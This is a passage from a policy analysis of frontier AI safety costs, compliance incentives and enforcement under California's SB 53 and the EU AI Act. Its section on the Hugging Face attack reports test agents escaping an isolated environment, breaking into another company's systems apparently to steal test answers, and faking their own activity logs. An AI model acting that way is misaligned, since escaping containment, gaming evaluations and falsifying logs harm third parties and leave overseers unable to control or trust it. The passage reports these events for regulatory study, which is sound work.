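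*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) argues that paperwork and testing costs encourage firms to avoid as much of the Act as they can while keeping to its letter. If so, the temptation should be strongest for small firms. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, considered the most demanding requirements in a draft of the EU's code of practice mostly feasible for big companies, according to *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

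### Security and withheld capability

Security is the hardest of the six to price. A developer that wants to stop thieves from copying a model may need special hardware and guards, and its own researchers lose time when they cannot freely use the model. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion, or 55 per cent of its revenue, on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, but that total does not show how much went to security. The company's 2026 training delay, which was partly for security, suggests that lost time may be a large part of the burden.

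Companies' own accounts of safety costs also depend on the audience. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi argues that the share prospectus plays down Anthropic's willingness to pay real costs for safety. A company lobbying against a rule has an incentive to emphasize those costs.

Some measures reduce sales because customers dislike them. Anthropic required business customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, apparently to check for misuse. It dropped the requirement after "a lot of feedback", according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Could Steal SpaceX’s IPO Crown*, and replaced it with a system that lets customers control how their data is stored and reviewed.

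Anthropic also told investors that it had materially reduced sales for distillation, in which a customer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation accounted for 5 to 7 per cent of the company's revenue, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's revenue rises 45% to $16.8 billion in Q3 ahead of IPO*. At third-quarter revenue, that share would be roughly $850 million to $1.2 billion a quarter, and Anthropic gave up some part of it. The lost revenue is a poor measure of what safety costs, because the customers may have been training rival models and Anthropic had a commercial reason to stop them.

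Filtering training data also makes a model less capable on the filtered subject. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) measures this loss by how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to do equally well on that subject. If a filtered model trained with 100 units of computing power does only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 10, filtering has cancelled the benefit of nine-tenths of the computing power. The study found that the loss grows as models get larger. Developers intend this loss when the subject is weapons, but vaccine researchers may need some of the same biology.

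### A classifier compared with a week's delay

Anthropic's finances allow a rough comparison of the costs of a classifier and a short delay. The company's revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.96 billion in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Business Standard's *Anthropic's Q3 revenue jumps to $16.8 billion ahead of planned IPO* reports a gross margin of 85 per cent, so the direct cost of serving customers was 15 per cent of revenue, or $2.54 billion.

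If this cost is all for computing power and does not yet include a classifier, a classifier run on all traffic would cost $25 million a quarter if it added 1 per cent, and $603 million if it added 23.7 per cent.

Releasing a new model a week late would cost the company about $415 million in revenue. This estimate assumes that existing models stay on sale and that all of the company's growth depends on new models, so its growth runs a week behind for one quarter and then catches up. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the two quarters, or about $415 million for each of the 13 weeks. The company would save the cost of serving the lost sales, so it would lose $353 million in gross profit.

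The 85 per cent margin may be too high. An analyst quoted by Asianet Newsable estimated 44 per cent, which is closer to the 40 per cent that the research group Epoch AI used for 2025. The table shows the results for both margins.

| Cost to Anthropic in one quarter | At an 85% margin | At a 44% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that adds 23.7% | $603 million | $2.25 billion |
| Classifier that adds 1% | $25 million | $95 million |
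| One-week delay, in lost gross profit | $353 million | $183 million |

On these assumptions, a week's delay costs more than the newer classifier but less than the older one. Wrongful refusals add little to the cost. If they reduced the company's sales by 0.05 per cent, it would lose about $8 million a quarter.

Assuming that all growth depends on new models probably exaggerates the cost of delay, since some new customers would have come anyway. At the 85 per cent margin, the delay costs the same as the newer classifier if about 7 per cent of growth depends on when the new model is released. At the 44 per cent margin, the share is about 52 per cent. But the calculation leaves out customers who switch to a rival during the delay and never return, which would add to the cost of delay.

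C in the compliance condition is therefore small for a rule that requires a classifier like the newer one, and a modest expected penalty could be enough to make developers comply. C is much larger for a rule that requires delay, though it is smaller if rivals have to wait too.

### How scrubbers became cheaper

These prices can change, and supporters of regulation argue that a legal requirement can lower them. Their best-known example is the scrubber, a device that removes sulphur dioxide from a power plant's exhaust. A power company has little reason to buy one unless the law limits its emissions.

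Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell studied the US history of SO2 control in two 2005 papers, *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* and *Control of SO2 emissions from power plants*, using patents, public research budgets, conference papers, expert interviews and cost data. They found that both regulation and the expectation of it stimulated invention. Measures that created demand for the technology appeared to prompt more invention than measures such as public research funding. As more plants installed scrubbers, existing ones became predictably cheaper to run, and new ones became cheaper to build and more efficient.

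The cost reductions came largely from experience. If costs fall by 10 per cent each time total installed capacity doubles, a scrubber that cost 100 would cost about 73 after three doublings. A law can start this process by creating the first buyers. But the history of one technology in one country cannot show how much cheaper scrubbers would have become without the rules.

In 1990 Congress introduced tradable permits for sulphur dioxide, so scrubbers had to compete with other ways of cutting emissions, such as burning cleaner coal. *Technological Change for Sulfur Dioxide Scrubbers under Market-Based Regulation* found that scrubbers installed under the new law cost less to buy and run than older ones, but that this looked like a one-time drop rather than a continual decline.

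Regulation can also make technology more expensive. O'Keefe and Frazier cite research that attributes much of the rise in the cost of nuclear power to increased and changing safety rules. Quality requirements account for an estimated 23 per cent of the cost of a nuclear plant's concrete and 41 per cent of the cost of its steel. Nuclear builders had to meet requirements that kept changing, unlike power companies that could buy a scrubber to meet a known limit.

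Misuse classifiers became cheaper within a year, although no law specifically required them. Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to improve them because the older version's computing cost and refusals had limited its use. General progress in AI also helped, since a newer base model and better software made the larger classifier about three times cheaper to run before the researchers added the probe. A legal requirement might still matter for developers that would otherwise not use classifiers, and they can now copy a published method. Taylor and colleagues found that government support for technical conferences helped spread knowledge about scrubbers, and regulators could do something similar for AI safeguards.

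### Whether regulation can pay for itself

In 1995 the business scholars Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that pollution is often a sign of waste, and that a well-designed environmental rule can push a company to find improvements that save more money than compliance costs. Economists now call this the Porter hypothesis. It challenges the classical view that regulation is a cost that makes firms divert money from other uses, which Stewart (2010) describes in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation in the United States*.

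Economists distinguish a weak form of the Porter hypothesis, in which regulation leads to more innovation, from a strong form, in which the company also ends up better off. Suppose a safety measure costs 10 and brings the developer a private benefit of 4. If a law leads engineers to cut the cost to 6, the weak form holds, but the developer still loses 2. If they cut it to 3, the developer gains 1 and the strong form holds too.

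The main objection to the strong form is that a profit-seeking company would already have looked for such savings. Porter and van der Linde replied that managers have limited time and information and miss many of them, as managers did at the factory with the unmeasured solvent leak described earlier. In 2013 Stefan Ambec and three colleagues reviewed two decades of research on the hypothesis. They found the evidence fairly clear for the weak form and mixed for the strong form, though recent studies gave the strong form more support.

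The strong form of the Porter hypothesis seems less likely to hold for frontier AI safeguards that mainly protect outsiders. A factory that stops a leak keeps the solvent it would have lost, but a developer gains nothing extra to sell when its model refuses a question about weapons. The hypothesis is more plausible for security measures, because the theft of a model harms the developer itself.

Even the weak form could make a law more effective. In the earlier compliance example, the measure was worth 8 to the developer once the law applied. The developer would therefore refuse it at a cost of 10 but adopt it at a cost of 6, with no increase in fines or inspectors.

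### Rules that wait for automation

In a January 2026 paper published by the Institute for Law & AI, O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI to reduce the cost of compliance. They propose "automatability triggers", which would delay a rule until AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply.

O'Keefe and Frazier give the example of a law against exporting certain models without permission. It would cover models that cost more than $10 million in computing power to train and that make it much easier for a non-expert to engineer a pathogen. Checking for that ability now takes expert labour, which a small company may struggle to afford. The law would therefore not take effect until one month after the US Secretary of Commerce finds that an automated test exists. The test would have to cost no more than $10,000 per model, be available to every company the law covers, and wrongly clear or flag no more than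 1 per cent of models. They offer these numbers only as illustrations.

This kind of trigger caps the cost for both small and large companies, and it gives software firms reason to expect a market for the test. But as O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge, dangerous models may arrive before the test does.

The accuracy requirement could make the wait long. To be 95 per cent confident that a test misses no more than 1 per cent of dangerous models, officials would have to see it identify about 300 of them without a miss. So few developers train frontier models that researchers would probably have to create most of the test cases artificially.

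Much of the automation needed for compliance may already exist for other tasks. Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to Financial Express, so AI can probably also prepare many of the reports that regulators want. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* argues that developers will have little choice but to automate compliance, because people could not check future AI systems quickly enough, however much developers spent.

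O'Keefe and Frazier separate administrative costs, such as filing reports, from substantive costs, such as redesigning a product. AI could reduce some substantive costs too, for instance by searching another model for weaknesses or monitoring a network for intruders. But it cannot guard a data centre in person, replace human testers where a rule requires them, or shorten a fixed waiting period like the one Amodei has proposed.

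Cheaper paperwork may even encourage developers to comply only on paper. If AI can write a convincing safety plan in an afternoon, a developer can meet a planning requirement at almost no cost, whether or not it intends to carry out the plan. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that companies using approved compliance software could face fewer inspections, unless they give the software misleading information. A regulator would still have to check some of those companies by other means to enforce that exception.

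## What frontier developers have done under the California and EU rules

Frontier developers have faced binding safety rules in California since January 2026, and the European Union gained the power to enforce its own that August. Both sets of rules let companies write most of their own safety plans, so a company could meet the formal requirements at little cost. The rules have clearly led to new documents and seem to have changed some reporting procedures, but there is little sign yet that they have changed what companies train or release.

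### What the two laws require

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a frontier framework, follow it, and publish a transparency report on each new frontier model. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a developer must also notify the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident."

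According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* web page, a large developer must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts these summaries and the incident reports from California's public records law, so the public cannot request them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August 2026 that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

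*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that the state trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence because they know the most about their own models. The law also gives officials some power to check that evidence, and is partly meant to gather evidence for later laws. New York and Illinois have since drawn up similar frameworks.

The EU AI Act requires frontier developers to mitigate risks as well as assess them. Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must address risks of large-scale harm, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. These duties took effect in August 2025,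 but the Commission could not investigate providers, order changes or impose fines until 2 August 2026.

A voluntary Code of Practice gives companies one way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Meta must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

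### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. Anthropic wrote that much of the framework came from practices it had followed for years, and that the law formalised what responsible developers already did voluntarily.

Anthropic expected SB 53 to matter more later, because developers could no longer quietly abandon their commitments as models improved or competition grew. But SB 53 binds a developer to the framework it publishes under the law, and Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document that might go further. The law did not stop Anthropic from loosening its stricter commitments in the February 2026 revision described earlier, presumably because the company treated them as voluntary.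 However, Anthropic made the change openly and gave its reasons.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

An early test of whether a developer had broken its own framework involved GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, meaning OpenAI thought it might help someone do serious damage by hacking.

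The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release broke SB 53. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Preparedness Framework calls for extra safeguards on such models to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place.

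OpenAI replied that it needed them only if a model could also work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the safety report released with the model. Its tests and its own experts had found no such autonomy. But OpenAI also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led the rankings for completing tasks on its own. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the original wording ambiguous.

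The California attorney general, who enforces SB 53, would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no official finding appears to be public, so the claim that OpenAI broke the law remains an allegation. But the dispute showed a difficulty in holding companies to plans they write themselves. OpenAI wrote the rule, decided what it meant, and published that interpretation only when it released the model.

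### OpenAI's later document

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document designed to meet "baseline legal requirements" in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) wrote in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework would remain the foundation of its approach to severe risks. OpenAI says the practices in the Preparedness Framework sometimes go beyond the legal requirements.

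| | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (legal) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Does not depend on legal thresholds for computing power | Models that the California and EU laws cover |
| Models that could greatly help hackers | Extra safeguards against deception and sabotage, at least if the model is also highly autonomous | "Appropriate" safeguards, with no specific ones for each level of capability |
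| A rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its requirements | No such exception |

The Midas Project would find its allegation harder to make under the new legal document, because it would have to argue that OpenAI's safeguards were not "appropriate". In February it could point to particular safeguards that seemed to be missing. The new document is stricter in one respect, since it has no exception for when rivals are careless. OpenAI can still revise it if industry practice changes, but has promised to publish material changes and its reasons within 30 days.

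The legal document does commit OpenAI not to deploy a model until the risk that remains after safeguards is at an acceptable level. But OpenAI decides what level is acceptable, and whether a model has crossed a danger threshold is a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence. A company can therefore follow such a rule in good faith and still release almost any model it considers safe enough.

Two other passages suggest that the law has changed the document's wording more than its substance. The document covers harmful manipulation, one of the risks on the EU's list, but sets no capability levels for it, and OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. It also states that OpenAI "may" seek advice from outside experts. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible, describes outside testing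 of highly capable models as an obligation under the Act. OpenAI does use outside testers, so the gap may be only in the wording, though the company has promised to follow the document as written.

### Whether binding promises discourage ambitious ones

If the law punishes a company for breaking its published promises, the company may promise less. Suppose an ambitious promise earns a developer goodwill worth 3, but there is a one-in-four chance that circumstances change and keeping the promise would cost 20. Without a law, the developer would break the promise in that case and lose 8 in reputation. The expected loss is 2, which is less than the 3 gained, so the promise is worth making.

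Now suppose a law adds an expected penalty of 16 for a breach. Breaking the promise would cost 24, so the developer would keep it at a cost of 20. The expected cost of making the promise rises to 5, which is more than the goodwill it earns, so the developer leaves the promise out of its legal framework. If it can put the same promise in a separate voluntary document, it still gains 1, as before the law.

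The law could also have the opposite effect, because customers and recruits may value a promise more if a court can enforce it. If an enforceable promise earned goodwill worth 7, the developer would gain 2 by putting it in the legal framework and would prefer to do so.

Anthropic and OpenAI both chose to have two documents, as the first version of the example predicts. OpenAI's legal document is also vaguer about safeguards than the wording behind the Midas Project's accusation three months earlier. This is some evidence for that version, but there are innocent explanations. A company may want its technical policy to define dangerous models and catastrophic risks differently from the laws. OpenAI also had to satisfy both California and the EU, and a single legal document avoids duplication. Specific safeguards can go out of date quickly, so a company might reasonably keep them in a policy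 that it can revise more freely. Fines under SB 53 are at most $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size, so fear of a fine is unlikely to be the main reason.

Timing is also a problem for the theory that regulation led companies to weaken their safety promises. KQED reported that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger thresholds. But Google DeepMind and OpenAI had added clauses about their rivals' conduct by April 2025, five months before California passed SB 53. California's law cannot have caused those changes unless the companies anticipated it. The EU had already adopted its Act, so the companies may have been anticipating its rules, but competition is a simpler explanation and fits the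 clauses' focus on rivals.

Stronger evidence would be a company removing promises from a binding document but continuing to keep them. That would suggest that the company feared liability more than the cost of the safeguards. The public record does not show that Anthropic or OpenAI has done this, and there is even less public information about Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Whether those three signed the Code is weak evidence of how they build models.

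### The attack on Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack with their usual safeguards switched off, in what it believed was an isolated environment. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, apparently to steal the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part in the July attack. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own test.

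California's emergency office decided that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The law mainly covers incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers some dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model, but not during a safety evaluation. METR, a research organisation that investigated the attack with OpenAI's permission, found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks deceptive but happened during an evaluation.

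OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly on 21 July, although SB 53 did not require it to. The most important known failure of control at a frontier developer therefore became public because the victim noticed it and the company chose to explain it. SB 53 was meant to give officials evidence about dangerous models, but it contributed little in this case. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their own models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and SB 53 did not cover those incidents either. Because no law requires developers to disclose such incidents, the silence of other developers is weak evidence that they have had none.

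OpenAI might still have breached the part of SB 53 that requires it to follow its framework. Nearly eight weeks before it disclosed the attack, OpenAI wrote in its Frontier Governance Framework that it continuously monitored the environments where its frontier models ran, and by default isolated them with restricted outgoing connections. The test environment restricted connections, but the agents found a flaw and got around the restrictions. The claim about monitoring is harder to reconcile with events. However, the framework covers internally used models only "in some cases", so OpenAI could argue that it did not apply to an unreleased model.

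Commentators also disagree about whether EU law required a report. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack probably falls outside the reporting rules, because the AI Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, replies that GPT-5.6 Sol was a released product available in Europe, so its provider had to report serious incidents. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, adds that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and that it is unclear how it applies when a model escapes from a contained test.

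Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had sent incident reports to the AI Office despite the legal doubt. This is probably the best evidence that either law has changed a developer's procedures. California and the EU require reports of different incidents, and only the EU says it received reports under its AI law. But OpenAI had also told law enforcement, other authorities and the public, so it might have informed the AI Office without any legal duty. The reports were also incomplete. Virkkunen said the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press and lacked full information, partly because the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

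### What attorneys general did next

State attorneys general reacted sooner than the AI regulators and relied mostly on older laws. On 3 August 2026, 15 of them wrote to OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They told the company to preserve its records and protect whistleblowers, and asked it to stop tests that prompt its models to carry out advanced attacks until it could show that it could run them responsibly. They mentioned consumer protection and data privacy laws, which many attorneys general enforce. California's attorney general was not among them, and the letter does not have the force of a court order.

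The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, began an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, according to Adevărul's *Procurorul General al Californiei deschide o nouă anchetă după scandalul AI-urilor*, which cites Reuters. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack and subpoenaed OpenAI around the end of September.

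California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control, but missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It also alleges that the company told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of these incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that the figure comes from the company's own reports and does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on the allegations.

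OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. The company said it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents act against its instructions, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

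The state's two claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance, not for a breach of SB 53. The state may have chosen these older laws because they allow broader remedies. Under them, it is asking a court to order changes in how OpenAI operates and to make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, whereas SB 53 provides for a civil penalty. A breach of SB 53 could still help the state's case, since the unfair competition law also covers "unlawful" business practices.

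If California wins on the claim that OpenAI misled the public, separating legal documents from voluntary ones may protect companies less than it seems to. A company could then be sued over a false assurance in a blog post or a voluntary policy. That would make existing promises more reliable, but it would also give companies a reason to word all their safety statements cautiously, not just those in the document they publish under SB 53.

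### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information in August 2026, within a month of receiving its new powers. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers of general-purpose models, dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms, gives 29 August.

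The later date cannot be right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its powers that week. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported the same day that more than 30 companies had received requests. The confusion probably comes from Virkkunen's LinkedIn post about the requests. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) dates the post to the last weekend of August, which began on the 29th.

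According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen said in October that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety, and about 20 had received questions about copyright and training data. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. The safety questions covered how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside testers, what they do with the testers' recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release.

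These questions concern conduct more directly than a published framework does. A company that has promised "appropriate" security has to tell the AI Office what it has in place. The Commission also sent guidance on how outside evaluations should work, which might change procedures even if the Commission never imposes a fine. It has not published the companies' answers, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether any developer gave testers more access or tightened its security as a result.

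On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had occurred in Europe. Three days later it was still analysing the replies to its August requests. Virkkunen called requests for information the usual first step and said that formal investigations were possible.

### Decisions about training and release

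OpenAI made the clearest change to its development work after the Hugging Face attack. It paused development and testing of its advanced models, including Astra, for two weeks and tightened its security and monitoring, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026), a machine-written summary of news reports. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that the company also said it would test agents in more isolated environments and spend significantly more on intervening when they misbehave.

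Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act is known to have required OpenAI's pause. The attack had embarrassed OpenAI and harmed another company, which gave OpenAI strong reasons to stop and investigate. Fear of lawsuits may have added to these reasons, so the law may have changed OpenAI's conduct through the general threat of liability, without any specific duty to halt development. The 15 attorneys general had written to OpenAI in early August, before the OECD summary appeared on 19 August, but this timing does not show whether their letter influenced the company.

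OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026 after a delay that the US government had requested, according to the German broadcaster DW. The request was not made under the California or EU rules. In June, President Trump had ordered federal reviews of the most powerful AI systems before their release. The delay shows that a frontier developer will hold back a finished model when officials ask before its release. SB 53 gives California officials no set point at which to ask, because a developer can release a model without waiting for approval.

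Anthropic's postponement of its next training run was larger but voluntary. Google delayed Bard in Europe before either law existed. There is no evidence in any of these cases that a framework under SB 53 or a duty under the AI Act to reduce systemic risk led a company to delay, cancel or redesign a model.

That is weak evidence that the laws have no such effect. The EU could not fine anyone until August 2026, and a developer that dropped a risky feature on its lawyers' advice would have little reason to announce it. Researchers could estimate the effect of the pollution planning laws described earlier because factories reported their releases every year. Frontier developers publish no comparable figures on how often their models escape control or how much they spend on safety.

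OpenAI seems to think California's SB 53 is too weak. It opposed Senate Bill 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, but after the Hugging Face attack it called on California to strengthen SB 53. According to Goryachev, a technology commentator, OpenAI argues that public safety should not depend on a company finding its own failures. A stronger law would also bind OpenAI's competitors, so the request may be partly in its commercial interest.

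## Whether anyone can verify compliance, and whether penalties are large enough

A profit-seeking developer complies with a safety rule when the measure costs no more than its benefit to the developer plus the expected penalty for noncompliance, pF, where p is the chance of punishment and F is the size of the penalty. The new AI laws cap F, and that cap can be compared with the safety costs estimated earlier. The chance of punishment is harder to estimate because it depends on what regulators can see and on whether a good test result means that a model is safe.

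### Maximum fines and the cost of safety

*Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (California Legislature, 2025) sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. It applies to large developers that fail to publish a required document, make a prohibited false statement, fail to report an incident or break their own framework. Some summaries may give a higher figure because an earlier version of SB 53 set the maximum at $10 million. Amendments lowered it, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature.

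SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have tied penalties to the cost of the computing power used to train a model. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the maximum would have been 10 per cent of that cost for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

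The European Union can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a company risks such a fine if it withholds information, denies officials access to a model or ignores an order. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, 3 per cent is $600 million. California's maximum is $1 million, which such a company takes in about every 26 minutes.

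The table compares these fines with the cost of three safety measures for that company. It assumes that the company's growth and costs are in the same proportion to revenue as Anthropic's were in the third quarter of 2026, with an 85 per cent gross margin. It also assumes that the measures bring the company no private benefit.

| Safety measure | Cost | Chance of the maximum EU fine that would justify it | Share of the cost that one California penalty would cover |
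|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that adds 1% to computing costs, for a year | $30 million | 5% | 3.3% |
| One-week delay to a new model | $104 million | 17% | 1% |
| Classifier that adds 23.7%, for a year | $711 million | None, since the cost exceeds the fine | 0.1% |

In California, the company would still be better off without the cheap classifier even if it were certain to be punished for one violation. In the EU, a 5 per cent chance of the maximum fine would be enough to make the company pay for the classifier. But a real fine would probably be below the maximum. If it were a quarter of the maximum, the chance of being fined would have to be 20 per cent to make the company pay for the cheap classifier and 69 per cent to make it accept the week's delay.

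Small fines can have some effect, as they did at the paper mills described earlier, though mainly when compliance is cheap. An AI company might also lose customers or recruits after a public finding against it. California's penalty could be larger if a court counted one lapse as several violations.

The European Commission has imposed large fines under its other digital laws, including one of €890 million on Google, announced in July 2026, for breaching the Digital Markets Act. Soares reports that President Trump responded by accusing the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Researchers and campaign groups urged the Commission to use its new AI powers anyway. One of the organisers, Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI, said that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The fine a developer can expect therefore depends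 partly on how much trade conflict the Commission is willing to risk.

### Orders to change or withdraw a model

The Commission can also order a developer to add safeguards, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, if it has a serious and well-founded concern about systemic risk. Such an order could cost the developer far more than a fine. If the company with $20 billion in revenue earned a fifth of it in the EU, three months without sales there would cost it $1 billion.

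Officials have reason to use bans sparingly, since European users would also lose access to the model. The threat of a ban is most believable when the developer could make a cheap correction and keep selling, because then neither side expects the ban to last.

SB 53 gives California no comparable power, but the US federal government has restricted models without needing an AI safety law. According to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a study by the Washington research institute CSIS, the government used an export control directive on 12 June 2026 to block people who were not US citizens from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. However, export controls protect national security and do not set a general safety standard for developers.

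### What a regulator can observe

An inspector can measure a paper mill's discharges at the pipe, but a regulator of frontier AI relies on four kinds of evidence, and the developer produces most of it.

| Evidence | What a regulator can check | What calls for judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Whether the developer published them on time | Whether the promised safeguards are adequate |
| Test results | Whether the developer ran the tests and reported the results | Whether the results predict behaviour in use |
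| Internal use | Whether the developer sent its regular summary | Whether the summary leaves out a serious risk |
| Incidents | Whether a report arrived before the deadline | Whether the event was serious enough to report |

The easiest duties to enforce are therefore mostly duties to publish and report. A regulator can check a developer's website to see whether a framework exists, and check the date on a report to see whether it was late. The duties most directly aimed at preventing harm, such as applying suitable safeguards, have no agreed measure comparable to pounds of chloroform in pollution rules.

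Reporting deadlines are definite only once everyone agrees that an incident has happened. Illinois will give developers 72 hours from when they have enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred, compared with California's 15 days. But under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a loss of control or the theft of a model's weights counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. If the Hugging Face attack fell outside that definition, a shorter deadline would not have produced a report on it.

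The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would remove the injury condition for both kinds of incident. Under the bill, the Hugging Face escape would probably have counted as a loss of control, and OpenAI would have had to report it within 72 hours of forming a reasonable belief that it had happened.

Employees can reveal what a company's summaries omit, especially about models that only its own staff use. Illinois will require large developers to run an anonymous internal process for reporting concerns and to give monthly updates to the employee who raised one. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The EU lets workers report confidentially to the authorities, and the Commission can interview a company's staff during an investigation, according to AP's *EU to crack down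 on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026).

### How many people do the checking

The EU has assigned a few dozen officials to supervise the most capable models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts 36, and tportal counts 37. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reports that about 35 of the AI Office's roughly 145 employees work on these models, and that the task will probably need more than 150 people. AP reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, which may be the same team because the number is so close to the other counts.

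The AI Office sent safety questions to about ten companies in August, so the unit has fewer than four officials per company to read the answers, follow up on incidents and prepare any formal case. If the answers are not enough, the office can evaluate a model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). That would take staff who can design and run difficult tests.

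Recruitment has been slow because AI companies pay more than the EU's fixed salaries. The unit also had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. Its current head, Matthieu Delescluse, has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience in telecommunications policy, but had not worked directly on AI safety before taking the job. That background may suit him to managing a regulator, but the unit still needs specialists who can challenge a developer's technical claims.

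Comparable figures on staff and budgets are harder to find for the American bodies. California splits oversight between its emergency office and its attorney general, and Illinois has a similar arrangement. Neither state assigns oversight to an agency that specialises in testing AI.

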